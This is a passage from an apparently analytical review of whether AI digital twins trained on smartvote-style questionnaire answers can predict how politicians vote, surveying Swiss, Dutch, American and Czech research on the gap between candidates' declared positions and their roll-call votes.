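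The held-out questions are a sound test of whether a model can fill gaps in a questionnaire, but the candidate answered them on the same site and in the same campaign as the training questions, with the same voters in mind. If a candidate adjusted all 60 answers to please those voters, a model that reproduced the adjustments would score higher. The German test avoids some of this overlap by using another questionnaire, but that one also records what parties declare. A score of 70.7 therefore reflects only stated positions.

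### Twins that vote

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) traces the idea of a digital twin that votes to a 2018 proposal by César Hidalgo for software agents that would let citizens take part in many more decisions than they have time for. In the paper's experiment around Brazil's 2022 election, 267 volunteers chose between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. Models fine-tuned on data from half of the volunteers correctly predicted up to 76.7 percent of the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political orientation. They usually did better than a rule that assumed people always prefer their own side's proposals. Here too, all six models predicted left-leaning participants' choices best.

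Berdoz and colleagues warn against real-world use of their proposal until models represent the political camps equally well, and they want future twins to indicate how confident they are. The first condition is demanding because errors that lean in one direction don't cancel out when votes are counted. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model predict how thousands of Americans voted in three presidential elections. The models correctly predicted the votes of 85 percent of individuals, but they missed some demographic groups' vote shares by 10 points or more. Asking the model repeatedly and taking the majority answer didn't help, because it made the same mistakes each time.

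More data about each person may not be enough either. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built a model, or "twin", of each person from their answers to over 500 questions, then asked both the people and their twins new questions. The twins scored 0.748 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and models given only the person's demographics scored 0.746. The full twins were somewhat better at predicting who would answer higher or lower than others, but the correlation was still only about 0.2. Most of these questions were not about politics. Political opinions tend to be more strongly correlated with one another, so political twins could well do better.

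Even a twin that filled in the questionnaire perfectly would have no evidence of how the person decides. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) define digital representation as simulating a person's behaviour so that the collective decision comes out the same, which is a standard for enacted positions. On the Swiss nuclear bill, a twin that had learned whether a candidate wants new plants would also have had to decide on the referral and the counter-proposal. It could have abstained as well, an option the Swiss models never had.

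One could argue that a twin should follow what people say because their votes are subject to pressure. A voter who chose a candidate for their smartvote answers might prefer a twin that keeps to those answers over a member of parliament who doesn't. The proposal is coherent, but such a twin would hold politicians to their declarations instead of predicting or replacing their decisions, and its supporters would have to defend it on those grounds. The gap between word and vote may be smaller for ordinary citizens, who don't answer to a party group, but it is harder to measure because their ballots are secret. The people who might benefit most from a twin are those who don't vote, and they leave no enacted position to check it against. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) nevertheless simulates such people with more than 50,000 AI personas, including for a vote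 in the Swiss town of Aarau in which 1,703 of 14,310 eligible citizens took part.

A twin could also ask its owner. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform of the same name where AI agents debate on behalf of absent users, who can later edit or withdraw what an agent wrote. Opinions that agents produced on their own resembled one another more than those written after an interview with the user on the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Users' corrections would catch some of these errors and would also be a new kind of training data, since they record what a person does when faced with a decision made in their name. But users would have to spend time checking, and a twin is meant to save them that time.

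## How Swiss members of parliament voted after answering the questionnaire

A model trained on a politician's questionnaire answers can predict that politician's votes only if the votes follow the answers. Between 2003 and 2009, members of the Swiss National Council voted as they had answered on the smartvote questionnaire in about 85 percent of cases. Most of the exceptions seem to come from members who voted with their party group after it took a position that conflicted with their answer.

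*The Strength of Promissory Representation* (Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner, 2009) made the first such comparison. Earlier research on election promises had mostly compared party manifestos with what governments later did. That works well in Britain, where one party usually governs alone and can carry out its programme. In Switzerland, the largest parties govern together, majorities change from one bill to the next, and candidates of the same party often disagree. A party's manifesto is therefore a poor guide to any one member's declared positions, but smartvote, which started in 2003, recorded these for each candidate.

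### Matching 34 questions with votes

The researchers searched the National Council's debates and found 34 roll-call votes on matters that smartvote had asked about in identical or nearly identical form. Fifteen of the questions came from the 2003 questionnaire and 19 from the 2007 one. Topics included joining the European Union, adoption by same-sex couples, a minimum wage and a ban on building minarets. The researchers compared answers only with votes held before the next election, so the two were at most four years apart. The data contain 4,944 pairs of an answer and a vote from 254 members, including those who replaced a colleague during the term.

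Five of the 34 votes took place before the election that the questionnaire was for, most of them only weeks before. The old parliament voted on a smoking ban in public buildings and restaurants, for example, on 4 October 2007, in its last weeks. These five votes can't show whether members kept to their stated positions after the election, and members would have had little time to change their minds.

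Schwarz and colleagues gave each pair a 1 if the vote agreed with the answer and a 0 if it didn't:

| smartvote answer | Voted yes | Voted no | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rather yes | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rather no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 1 | 0 |

One of the 2007 questions was about lowering the voting age to 16, and the National Council voted on this on 24 September 2008. Suppose a member had answered "Rather yes". A yes vote scores 1, and a no vote or an abstention scores 0. If the member was absent, there is no answer-vote pair to count. If the member has 20 pairs, of which 16 votes agree with the answer, three contradict it and one is an abstention, the congruence rate is 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. If abstentions were excluded like absences, it would be 16 out of 19, or 84 percent.

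The table counts Yes and Rather yes as the same answer, which is debatable. The researchers also tried finer scales with up to five steps and found largely the same results about what makes members change position.

### How often votes and answers agreed

In *Keeping Promises* (2014), Fivaz, Louwerse and Schwarz reanalysed the same 34 votes by the same 254 members, but left out abstentions. Their study refines the first rather than independently confirming it, because both use the same data and Schwarz worked on both. The first study averages the members' individual rates, while the second counts all of a party's pairs together.

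| Party | Schwarz and colleagues, abstention counts as a mismatch | Fivaz and colleagues, abstentions left out |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 89.4% | 93.7% |
| Social Democrats (SP) | 90.7% | 93.4% |
| Swiss People's Party (SVP) | 84.1% | 86.6% |
| Liberals (FDP) | 77.2% | 80.3% |
| Christian Democrats (CVP) | 72.5% | 75.8% |
| All members | about 85% | 86.3% |

The second analysis has 144 fewer pairs than the first, about 3 percent, and these are presumably the abstentions. Counting them as mismatches would lower the overall rate from 86.3 to 83.8 percent, slightly below the round figure of 85 percent that Schwarz and colleagues give. Giving each abstention half credit would make the rate 85.2 percent. Excluding abstentions therefore makes little difference overall, but it matters more for the SVP, which accounts for 57 of the 144 pairs. Its rate would fall by almost four points, to 82.8 percent,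 if abstentions counted as mismatches. The order of the parties stays the same either way.

Neither rule is clearly right. A member who ticked Yes and then abstains has withheld support that voters had reason to expect, but for one who ticked Rather yes, abstaining may honestly express doubt. Absences may be a bigger problem because they are more common. For the 15 votes held after the 2007 election, 191 members could have produced 2,865 pairs, and the data contain 2,540. Some of the missing 11 percent belong to members who joined or left partway through, but most are probably absences. A member who didn't want to vote against an earlier answer could leave the chamber. There is no evidence that members did this often, but if they did, both studies would overstate how well votes followed answers.

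Social Democrats voted against their answers in about one case in 15, and Christian Democrats, whose party has since become part of The Centre, in about one in four. In a parliament without a fixed coalition, the Christian Democrats and the FDP usually decide whether the left or the right gets a majority, and they do so by accepting compromises, so the gap doesn't mean that the Social Democrats are more honest. The Greens, for example, can vote exactly as they declared and still lose. Fivaz and colleagues similarly note that policy stays the same when a member votes as declared but is on the losing side.

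In all five parties, the rates at which individual members voted as declared differ no more than would be expected by chance. In both the CVP and the FDP, the least consistent member voted as declared only half the time, while the most consistent reached 86 percent in the CVP and 94 percent in the FDP. But each member has only about 19 matched votes. If every CVP member had the same 72.5 percent chance of voting as declared each time, their rates would still have a standard deviation of about 10 points. The actual standard deviation was 9 points.

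The statistical model of Fivaz and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In its simplest version, congruence varied between parties and between issues, but the estimated variation between individual members was zero. The data therefore contain hardly any sign that some politicians are generally more reliable than their party colleagues. A digital twin of one politician would have to learn on which issues that person votes against their stated positions.

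Schwarz and colleagues consider 85 percent notably high, and they contrast it with a 2006 survey in which roughly 30 percent of respondents disagreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises. Studies of manifestos had found that single-party governments in Britain fulfilled over 80 percent of their pledges and coalition governments about 70 percent. Fulfilling a pledge is harder than voting in line with a questionnaire answer, however, because a government has to get the policy enacted. On a yes-or-no vote, random voting would also match the answer half the time.

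### Firm answers and mild ones

How firmly a member had answered made a large difference. Fivaz and colleagues break down 4,738 of the pairs by the answer that the member had ticked:

| smartvote answer | Voted yes | Voted no | Share voting as declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1,701 | 163 | 91% |
| Rather yes | 394 | 226 | 64% |
| Rather no | 146 | 337 | 70% |
| No | 116 | 1,655 | 93% |

Overall, 92 percent of votes matched the member's earlier answer when it was firm and 66 percent when it was mild, so a mild answer predicts the vote not much better than a coin toss. Mild answers make up less than a quarter of the answer-vote pairs but 57 percent of the mismatches.

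Some of these mismatches are hardly broken declarations. A candidate who answers "Rather yes" to a higher budget for the armed forces has told voters that they have reservations, and the bill that reaches parliament may contain exactly what they had reservations about. Counting a no vote as a full mismatch is harsh in that case. The figure for firm answers is more impressive, because those candidates had expressed no reservations that could explain a different vote.

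Members also voted as declared slightly less often after answering Yes or Rather yes (84 percent) than after answering No or Rather no (88 percent). One plausible reason is that a member who likes an idea may still reject a particular bill because of its cost or details, while one who dislikes the idea has less reason to vote for any version of it.

Berdoz and colleagues merged the four answer options into yes and no, which discarded one of the most informative parts of the questionnaire for predicting votes.

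### When a member disagrees with the party

Both studies used logistic regression to find out what makes a member depart from an answer. This method estimates how several features of a member, a party or a vote each affect the odds of an outcome while the others stay the same:

log [ p ÷ (1 − p) ] = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that the vote agrees with the answer, and p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds of agreement. Each x is a feature, such as whether the member sat in parliament before the election (1 if so, 0 if not), and b is its coefficient. Changing a feature from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds by e to the power of b, so a coefficient of 0 has no effect and a negative one makes agreement less likely.

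Disagreement with the party line has by far the largest coefficient. This feature is 1 if the member's smartvote answer conflicts with how the majority of the party group later voted. Schwarz and colleagues estimate the coefficient at −3.69, so such a conflict multiplies the odds of a mismatch between the member's answer and vote by 40. They write that it makes a change of mind some 40 times more likely, which is true of the odds but not of the probability.

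In the simpler counts, members whose answer contradicted the party line adopted the party's position in about two thirds of cases, so the odds of sticking to their answer were 1 to 2. If the odds are 40 times better when answer and party line agree, they are 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95 percent. The probability of a mismatch is then roughly 5 percent without a conflict and 67 percent with one, about 14 times as high, which is still a very large effect.

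Fivaz and colleagues found a coefficient of −3.98 and write that it makes the odds of a changed position about 500 times higher. This is an arithmetic error, because e to the power of 3.98 is about 54. The two estimates, 40 and 54, are therefore close, as one would expect from nearly identical data.

Answers matched votes about 84 percent of the time overall. Together with the figures above, this implies that roughly a sixth to a fifth of all answers contradicted the party line, and that those answers produced about three quarters of the mismatches. When members' answers agreed with their group, they almost always voted as they had answered.

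The coefficient measures how united party groups are when they vote. It does not show how they become united, so it does not establish that groups force their members into line. If all the members of a group voted together every time, for whatever reason, everyone whose answer differed from the group's position would be recorded as a mismatch, and the regression would find an even stronger effect of disagreement.

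Schwarz and colleagues suggest three explanations. The first is the influence of fellow members, either through open pressure or because people who work together come to think alike. Leaders of Swiss party groups have few formal means of disciplining members, so pressure would have to be mostly social. The second is that members had no strong view and saw no reason to vote differently from their group. The third is that some answers were strategic from the start, for instance because the question was a "hot potato" during the campaign. The bill may also have differed from the question in some way that mattered to the whole group, in which case its members would have changed position together without any of them giving in to pressure.

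The reanalysis offers some evidence on the second explanation, because its model includes the strength of the answer as a separate feature. Disagreement with the party line is just as strong a predictor in that model, so weak preferences can explain only part of the effect. However, a scale with two levels of strength is a crude measure of how much someone cares. Fivaz and colleagues emphasise incentives. Swiss voters can alter party lists and give individual candidates extra votes, so candidates gain from a distinct profile during the campaign. After the election, a parliamentary group has to agree on a position to win votes, which gives its members a reason to give up some of their more unusual views.

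The cause matters less for predicting a vote. When a member's own answer conflicts with the party line, the party line predicts the vote correctly about twice as often as the answer does.

### The other predictors

The next table shows how each remaining feature changes the odds that a vote agrees with the answer. A factor above 1 means agreement is more likely.

| Feature | Schwarz and colleagues | Fivaz and colleagues |
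|---|---|---|
| Firm answer instead of a mild one | not tested | 3.5 |
| Centrist party | 0.66 | also lower, on a different scale |
| Vote published by name | 1.6 | not tested |
| Member already in parliament | 1.3 | 1.2, not significant |
| Core issue of the party | 1.3 | 1.1, not significant |
| Canton with at most four seats | not tested in this form | 1.7, weakly significant |

The result for centrist parties also holds in the second analysis, even though the first study sorted parties into centrist and non-centrist and the second used how often each party was on the winning side of votes in parliament. Fivaz and colleagues write in one sentence of their conclusion that members of centrist parties are more likely to vote as they had answered, but this contradicts their own tables and must be a mistake.

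In another version of the model, which compared each party directly with the CVP, Greens and Social Democrats had about twice the CVP's odds of voting as declared, with the other features held constant. The SVP and the FDP no longer differed clearly from the CVP. The SVP's raw rate is 11 points higher than the CVP's, so most of that difference must come from the other features in the model. CVP members probably gave mild answers or disagreed with their own group more often.

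The effects of incumbency and core issues were small in the first study and not statistically significant in the second. The incumbency estimate fell only from 1.3 to 1.2, and the second result is compatible with either a small real effect or none. Schwarz and colleagues had thought incumbency could make members either more or less likely to vote as they had said they would, since experienced members have more settled views but may also feel freer to ignore what they once told voters.

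The two studies defined core issues differently. The first had no data on how much parties cared about each issue, so it counted as core the three policy areas, out of eight, where a party's candidates had given the most uniform smartvote answers. The second used political experts' ratings of how important each issue was to each party. The first definition partly measures unity, and a united party would be expected to vote as it answered whether or not it cares much about the issue. The effect disappeared under the second, better definition, which suggests that an issue's importance to the party adds little, at least once the model accounts for how firmly the member answered.

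The evidence on the effect of publication comes only from the first study. At that time an electronic system recorded every vote in the National Council, but only about a third of the votes were published with members' names, and members knew in advance which ones. They kept to their questionnaire answers more often in the published votes. The obvious explanation is that members are more likely to keep to their answers when journalists and interest groups are watching. Another is that members may ask for publication when they already intend to vote as they promised, since some votes were published only because at least 30 members had asked for it. The study didn't separate these votes from those that the law required to be published, so its results fit both explanations.

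The member's age, sex and language made no detectable difference in either study, nor did whether the vote was on a finished bill or only on a request for the government to look into one. The time between answer and vote also made no detectable difference in the second study. This is mildly reassuring about using older answers as data, but only for answers up to four years old. The 2015 comments that Stammbach and colleagues used in 2024 were more than twice that old.

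### Questions and candidates outside the comparison

The two questionnaires had 143 questions in total, and the researchers found a matching vote for 34, or about one in four. More of the 2007 questions may have come up later, since the data end in May 2009, only about a year and a half into the four-year term. But some questions never reach a vote, because political priorities change or the question is too general to match any bill. Members' answers to these questions may be as sincere as their other answers, or less so because nobody will ever check them against a vote.

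Parliament also votes on many matters that no questionnaire mentions, and Fivaz and colleagues say they don't know whether smartvote-type answers would predict all of a parliament's votes. Predictions could be less accurate on these other votes, because members may follow their group more readily on technical matters where they never declared a position. But they could also be more accurate, because many of these votes are uncontroversial, and a prediction that everyone will vote yes would often be right.

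The Swiss researchers kept only votes that they judged to be a good or very good match for the question, but even these matches were imperfect. In the Dutch half of the chapter, where the researchers graded each match, closer matches went with higher congruence. Some of the Swiss votes that contradicted a questionnaire answer therefore probably did so because the bill differed from the question, and the true congruence rate may be a little higher than the measured one.

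Only elected members who had answered smartvote could be tested, which was 69.5 percent of those elected in 2003 and 93.5 percent in 2007. Losing candidates wrote most of the material in the Swiss training data, but nobody knows how they would have voted. Most of them would have been newcomers, and in the first study newcomers departed from their answers somewhat more often. They would also have joined party groups whose positions they had not helped shape, so their answers are probably less reliable than those of the people who won.

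Both studies used only the ticked answers, whereas Stammbach and colleagues trained their model on comments. In a comment, a politician can explain under what condition they would vote the other way, so a vote that seems to contradict the ticked answer might be consistent with the comment. No one seems to have tested this, although the comments and the votes of several parliaments are now available.

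The evidence is also old, since both studies cover a period before the 2015, 2019 and 2023 elections that supplied the training comments. According to a notice on smartvote's home page, a newer comparison based on data from 2019 to 2023 found that election promises and votes in parliament agree significantly more often than people tend to assume, with some deviations. The notice gives no congruence rate, number of matched votes or rule for abstentions, and refers readers to a blog post in German for more. The result fits the earlier findings, but the notice doesn't show whether the rate has risen or fallen since 2009, or whether the centre parties still have the lowest rate. smartvote also has an interest in the result, because its recommendations are useful only if candidates mean their answers.

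Researchers at the University of Zurich are developing a computer-assisted method that finds election promises in manifestos, speeches, videos and websites and compares them with what politicians do in parliament. This may eventually provide a broader test, because it would include promises that no questionnaire asked about. However, software would have to decide which vote corresponds to which promise, which Schwarz and colleagues did by hand for 34 questions.

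## Coalition and party pressure in the Netherlands and the United States

How closely votes follow questionnaire answers depends on a country's institutions as well as its politicians. After the Dutch election of 2006, opposition parties voted as they had answered in about 82 percent of cases, but governing parties did so in only 51 percent. American researchers have also compared candidates' answers with roll-call votes, but to find out when party pressure leads members of Congress to vote against their beliefs. They treat the answers as evidence of those beliefs.

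### Dutch parties in government and in opposition

The Dutch figures come from the same chapter as Fivaz and colleagues' reanalysis of the Swiss votes. The Dutch lower house mostly votes by show of hands and records votes by party rather than by member. Dutch voting advice applications also question parties instead of candidates. The researchers therefore compared each party's answer with its vote.

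They took statements from two applications of 2006, Stemwijzer and Kieskompas, and found 49 on which parliament later voted. A statement often had several matching votes, and in those cases the researchers used the position that the party had taken most often. If a party agreed with a statement and then voted for one related motion and against three, it counted as having voted against. Leaving out neutral answers gave 433 pairs of an answer and a voting position:

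| | Voted as stated | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Three governing parties | 51.0% | 134 |
| Seven opposition parties | 81.6% | 299 |
| All ten parties | 72.2% | 433 |

The governing parties were the Christian Democrats (CDA), Labour (PvdA) and the small Christian Union. Their votes matched their answers 51 percent of the time, about what one would expect if the two were unrelated. The ten parties together agreed with the statements about as often as they disagreed. If the same was true of the governing parties, they could have voted against every proposal and still matched about half of their answers.

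Before the election, the CDA said it favoured extending nuclear energy. Once in government, it voted against motions from the right-wing opposition for more nuclear power and motions from the left-wing opposition for a moratorium on new plants. The first set of votes contradicts its pre-election position and the second agrees with it, but neither set is much evidence of what the CDA thought of nuclear power. According to Fivaz and colleagues, the party seemed to prefer leaving the matter to the government.

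Many votes in the Dutch parliament are on opposition motions. Most of these motions fail, but they let opposition parties show their voters that they acted on their declarations. A governing party has good reasons to reject such a motion even when it agrees with the aim. It may have given up the point in coalition negotiations, or it may want its own ministers to handle the matter in a bill. The 51 percent therefore means that the governing parties' answers were a poor guide to their votes on other parties' proposals, not that these parties abandoned half of their aims.

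If governing parties reject most motions regardless of content, their votes will contradict their Yes answers more often than their No answers. The counts in the chapter's appendix fit this pattern. Parties that had agreed with a statement voted for it in 66 percent of cases, while parties that had disagreed voted against it in about 80 percent. In the Swiss data, the gap was only four points.

Fivaz and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for other differences between the parties. The odds that a governing party voted as it had answered were between six and seven times lower than for an opposition party. A party's size and its distance from the political centre made no detectable difference once the model included whether it governed. But all 134 governing-party pairs come from three parties in one cabinet, so anything else these parties had in common would also look like an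 effect of governing. Following the same party as it moved between opposition and government would be a stronger test. The researchers note that earlier analyses of the Dutch parliament also suggest a similar difference between governing and opposition parties.

Governing doesn't have this effect everywhere. The Swiss Social Democrats were also in government and voted as they had answered in more than nine cases out of ten. Swiss governing parties sign no binding coalition agreement, and parliament can't remove the government with a vote of no confidence, so a party can oppose its partners on one bill and support them on the next. The duty to vote with coalition partners seems to widen the gap. However, some of the difference between the countries may come from what the parliaments were voting on. In the Swiss study, 26 of the 34 votes were on government bills or parliamentary initiatives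 and eight were on motions, whereas a large majority of the Dutch votes were on motions.

### Important issues and close matches

Dutch parties kept to their answers more often on issues that mattered more to them. Political experts had rated each issue's importance to each party from 0 to 10, and each extra point multiplied the odds of voting as stated by about 1.3. A five-point difference would raise a 50 percent chance of voting as stated to about 77 percent. A likely reason is that parties entering a coalition give way on minor issues to protect their main ones. An earlier study of Dutch election pledges found no such effect, but it measured whether the government carried out pledges, not how parties voted.

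Agreement was also more likely when the vote and the statement were more closely matched, which the researchers graded from 50 (adequate, but on a somewhat different issue) to 100 (near-perfect). Fivaz and colleagues call the effect small, which is true for a single point, but their main model implies that the odds of agreement are about four and a half times as high at 100 as at 50. Another version of the model gives a factor of nearly three. A developer who used software to pair thousands of votes with questionnaire items would presumably get many loose matches and could easily mistake them for broken declarations.

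In Switzerland, firm answers predicted votes much better than mild ones. The Dutch regression showed no significant effect of this kind, but it included only 196 pairs because Stemwijzer didn't let parties indicate how strongly they agreed. In the Kieskompas counts, firm answers matched the vote in 87 percent of cases and mild ones in 69 percent. The Swiss estimate also lies within the Dutch margin of error, so the two results are compatible.

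Fivaz and colleagues conclude that in both countries the questionnaires are generally a good indication of how parties will act. That seems fair for the Dutch opposition but too generous for the governing parties. The conclusion also doesn't help voters much, because a party answers the questionnaire before anyone knows whether it will govern.

### American answers as a measure of belief

In the United States, Project Vote Smart asks every candidate for president, Congress, governor and the state legislatures to fill in a questionnaire. *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress* (Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder, 2022) uses the answers from seven elections between 1996 and 2008. Most questions ask whether the candidate supports a particular policy. Others ask about taxes or spending and offer six options, from "greatly increase" to "eliminate". As in Switzerland, candidates answer for themselves.

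Political scientists wanted answers that legislators gave outside the chamber because a voting record doesn't show why a member votes with their party. A Republican who always votes with other Republicans may agree with them or may be giving in to them. Ramey (2026), in *Measuring party loyalty*, calls agreement "loyalty by accident". To tell the two apart, researchers need to know how members would have voted without their party's influence, and answers given outside the chamber are one possible source of that information.

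Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart (2001), in *The Effects of Party and Preferences on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, used them in this way. They took the preferences of members of the House of Representatives from the questionnaires of 1996 and 1998 and compared them with roll-call votes in the three Congresses that sat between 1993 and 1998. If two members gave the same answers but belonged to different parties, and their votes differed systematically, party probably played a role. In a form adapted from Ramey's notation, a test of this type looks like this:

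Pr(member i votes yes on roll call j) = Φ(βⱼxᵢ − αⱼ + δⱼDᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the member's position on a left-right scale, and Dᵢ is 1 for a Democrat and 0 for a Republican. For each roll call, αⱼ describes how hard it was to get a yes vote, and βⱼ describes how strongly the vote divided left from right. The function Φ turns the total into a probability. The coefficient of interest, δⱼ, is the difference that party makes between members with the same preferences.

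Suppose a moderate Democrat and a moderate Republican gave identical answers, so that x is 0 for both, and α is also 0. If δ is 0, each has a 50 percent chance of voting yes. If δ is 1, the Democrat's chance rises to 84 percent and the Republican's stays at 50. Their answers can't explain the difference, so the model attributes it to party.

Ansolabehere and colleagues found that preferences and party both helped to predict votes, but party had an independent effect in only about 40 percent of roll calls. Party mattered most often on close votes, procedural votes and issues central to the parties' programmes. It mattered least often on matters of conscience such as abortion, and on issues such as gun control and affirmative action that don't fit neatly on the left-right scale. This pattern is more useful than an overall rate for a model trained on stated positions, because it suggests that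 a candidate's answer on abortion predicts the vote fairly well, while an answer about the budget needs a correction for party.

The older way of detecting party pressure relies on roll-call votes alone. Snyder and Groseclose (1997), in *Estimating Party Influence on Congressional Roll-Call Voting*, found pressure in virtually every Congress between 1871 and 1995. In the House after the Second World War, it was especially common on procedural votes, such as those to end debate. As Ramey explains, their method treats lopsided votes, those won by more than 65 percent of the chamber, as free of party pressure. It estimates members' preferences from those votes and then looks for party effects in the close ones. Ramey objects that nobody can be sure parties don't care about lopsided votes. Questionnaires avoid this problem because they measure preferences without using votes. Both methods find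 a lot of pressure on procedural votes, which is reassuring.

Ramey also objects that δ measures only the net difference between the parties, and this objection applies to the 2001 study as well. In the example above, the researchers can tell that party moved some votes, but not whether Democratic leaders pushed their moderates towards yes, Republican leaders pushed theirs towards no, or both.

### How well the answers measure belief

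Members of the first of the three Congresses answered the American questionnaires after they had voted, because that Congress ended almost two years before the 1996 election. Their answers can't have been promises about those votes. The answers can still measure belief if beliefs are stable, but members may have adjusted them to fit a record they had to defend. In that case, the answers would already reflect some party pressure, and 40 percent would be too low.

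There is fairly good evidence that candidates' stated positions are stable on average. Moskowitz and colleagues made about 700 comparisons between questionnaires that the same candidate had filled in two or more years apart. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average change was below 0.02 in each party, however they coded the answers. Neither party's candidates drifted as a group, although individual changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

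The researchers also compared the questionnaire scores with NOMINATE scores, which place members of Congress from left to right according to their votes. Across 868 cases with both scores, the correlation was 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect match. Much of that correlation comes from Democrats and Republicans being far apart on both measures. It was 0.79 among Democrats alone and 0.71 among Republicans. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation in voting scores that the answers account for, about 62 percent for Democrats and 51 percent for Republicans.

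A high correlation means that members rank in roughly the same order on the questionnaire as in their votes, so it isn't a congruence rate. If every Republican voted somewhat more conservatively than they had answered, by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect although many votes contradicted the answers. Moskowitz and colleagues needed this ranking because they wanted to know whether the questions could tell moderate members of a party from extreme ones.

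Researchers can repeat the questionnaire's questions for years, whereas Congress votes on different bills in every session. If members' voting scores move apart, the bills may have changed instead of the members. Using a constant set of questions, Moskowitz and colleagues found that the parties moved apart between 1996 and 2008 as more ideological legislators replaced moderate ones.

However, even identical questions can change meaning when the law changes. The researchers dropped the questions on capital gains and estate taxes because the tax laws of 2001 and 2003 had changed the rules. A candidate who wanted a lower estate tax in 2000 might have been satisfied a few years later and ticked "maintain", which would look like a change of mind. Training data that covers several elections, like the Swiss comments from 2015 to 2023, can contain the same kind of false reversal.

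Unanswered questions are a smaller problem in these data. Candidates who returned the questionnaire skipped an average of 9 percent of the questions that stayed the same throughout. Moskowitz and colleagues excluded the 11 percent of questionnaires that were missing at least a third of these answers, because a candidate who skips many questions can appear more moderate than they are.

### One scale for fifty states

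*The Ideological Mapping of American Legislatures* (Shor and McCarty, 2011) used the same questionnaire to compare legislators who never vote on the same bill, both across states and between the states and Congress. The study had roll-call votes from all the states since the mid-1990s, but a voting score only shows where a member stands among colleagues in the same chamber. A legislator in the middle of a conservative chamber may have the same score as one in the middle of a liberal chamber, even if their views are very different.

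Suppose that one legislator in Texas and one in Vermont each vote with the liberal side half the time. On the questionnaire, the Vermont legislator gives the liberal answer to 15 of 20 questions and the Texan to eight. The Vermont legislator is evidently more liberal, so the same voting score represents different positions in the two chambers. If enough members of both chambers have answered the questionnaire, researchers can estimate how voting scores in each chamber translate into positions on the questionnaire's scale. They can then use votes alone to estimate the positions of members who never answered.

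This procedure relies on the questionnaire to correct the votes. Its weak point is the assumption that votes and answers are related in the same way among members who answered and members who didn't. It also needs enough respondents in each state, and *Two Decades of Polarization in American State Legislatures* (Shor and McCarty, 2022) reports that their number varies widely.

### Broken promise or distorted vote

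A candidate might declare support for a carbon tax and, once elected, vote against one because the party opposes it. This counts as a broken promise in the studies by Fivaz and colleagues and by Schwarz and colleagues, but as a vote that no longer reflects the politician's belief in the American work. Both descriptions fit the same declaration and vote, so the congruence rate can't show which is right.

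The Dutch nuclear example fits the American reading rather well. The CDA probably still liked nuclear power when it voted against the motions, and its questionnaire answer described its view better than its votes did. Fivaz and colleagues describe questionnaire answers as only an indirect measure of promises, since parties have to take a position on topics they would have left out of a manifesto.

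Party effects were rarest on matters of conscience such as abortion, which supports the American reading. If the answers had been mere campaign talk, they should have predicted votes poorly there too. But voters and interest groups also watch abortion closely, so members may have kept to their answers for fear of losing their support. The reading also assumes that candidates answer more freely than members of Congress vote, although both answers and votes are public and have an audience to please.

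The amount of party pressure also matters, and studies that measure it without matching answers to votes give varied results. Matsusaka (2025) looked at votes that went against the views of a legislator's constituents and found that party pressure explained only a modest share of them, though the evidence wasn't entirely robust. Legislators seemed to vote mostly according to their own ideology. If so, party pressure may distort votes less than researchers using the American approach fear. *Party Pressure and Representation* (Kendall, 2026) nevertheless includes party pressure in its model of House votes, to avoid mistaking it for members' own ideology.

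Ramey identifies the votes that leaders cared about from their speeches on the House floor. Between 1989 and 2014, Republican leaders spoke on about 4.7 percent of roll calls and Democratic leaders on 5.9 percent. Ansolabehere and colleagues' figure of 40 percent is far higher, but it measures something different. Leaders can press members in private, and Ramey concedes that speeches may capture too few votes. He also gives an example of a voting record measuring loyalty badly. In January 2015, 25 Republicans voted against their leader, John Boehner, for Speaker of the House. By the usual measure, how often a member sides with the party on votes that divide the parties, 23 of them had been at least as loyal as the members who supported him.

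### Pledges in the Czech Republic

Voters sometimes treat a declaration as a promise. Before the 2013 Czech election, an anti-corruption campaign called Reconstruction of the State asked candidates to sign a pledge to vote for nine specific bills. About 1,500 signed, and 165 of them won seats in the 200-member Chamber of Deputies. The campaign reminded them of the pledge before important votes and published every deputy's record online, whether or not they had signed.

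*Electoral Consequences of Individual Politicians' Pledge Fulfilment* (Tománková, 2023) separates the effect of breaking a signed pledge to support certain bills from the effect of opposing those bills. Czech voters choose a party list and can also give preferential votes to individual candidates on it. Among 124 deputies who stood again in 2017, those who had broken the pledge lost preferential votes, while those who had voted against the same bills without signing it did not. Voters apparently punished deputies for breaking the pledge rather than for opposing the bills.

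Signatories also opposed the bills less often than the other deputies. This is weak evidence that signing changed how they voted, because candidates who already supported the bills were more likely to sign. Breaking the pledge may bring a larger penalty than departing from a questionnaire answer, because the campaign asked for an explicit commitment to named bills and made breaches easy to find. A candidate who ticks "Rather yes" on a website has committed to much less, and few voters will look up how the candidate later voted.

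Two other Czech studies compared questionnaire answers with votes, and their findings seem to conflict. Fivaz and colleagues report that Skop's *Are Voting Advice Applications (VAAs) Telling the Truth?* (2010) found a significantly lower rate of kept promises than they had found in Switzerland and the Netherlands. Skop suggested that this was because eastern European countries are young democracies. But Bílek's *Why Senators in the Czech Republic do not fulfill their Pre-Electoral Pledges?* examined 21,951 individual votes between 2014 and 2016 and concluded that senators kept to their earlier answers "to a considerable extent". Media attention and the importance of the topic affected whether they did so.

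The second result doesn't refute the first, since it covers later years and senators may behave differently from deputies. But it casts doubt on the age of a democracy as the sole explanation. So does the Dutch case, because the Netherlands is an old democracy and its governing parties' answers matched their votes only about half the time.

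## Candidates who answer strategically or not at all

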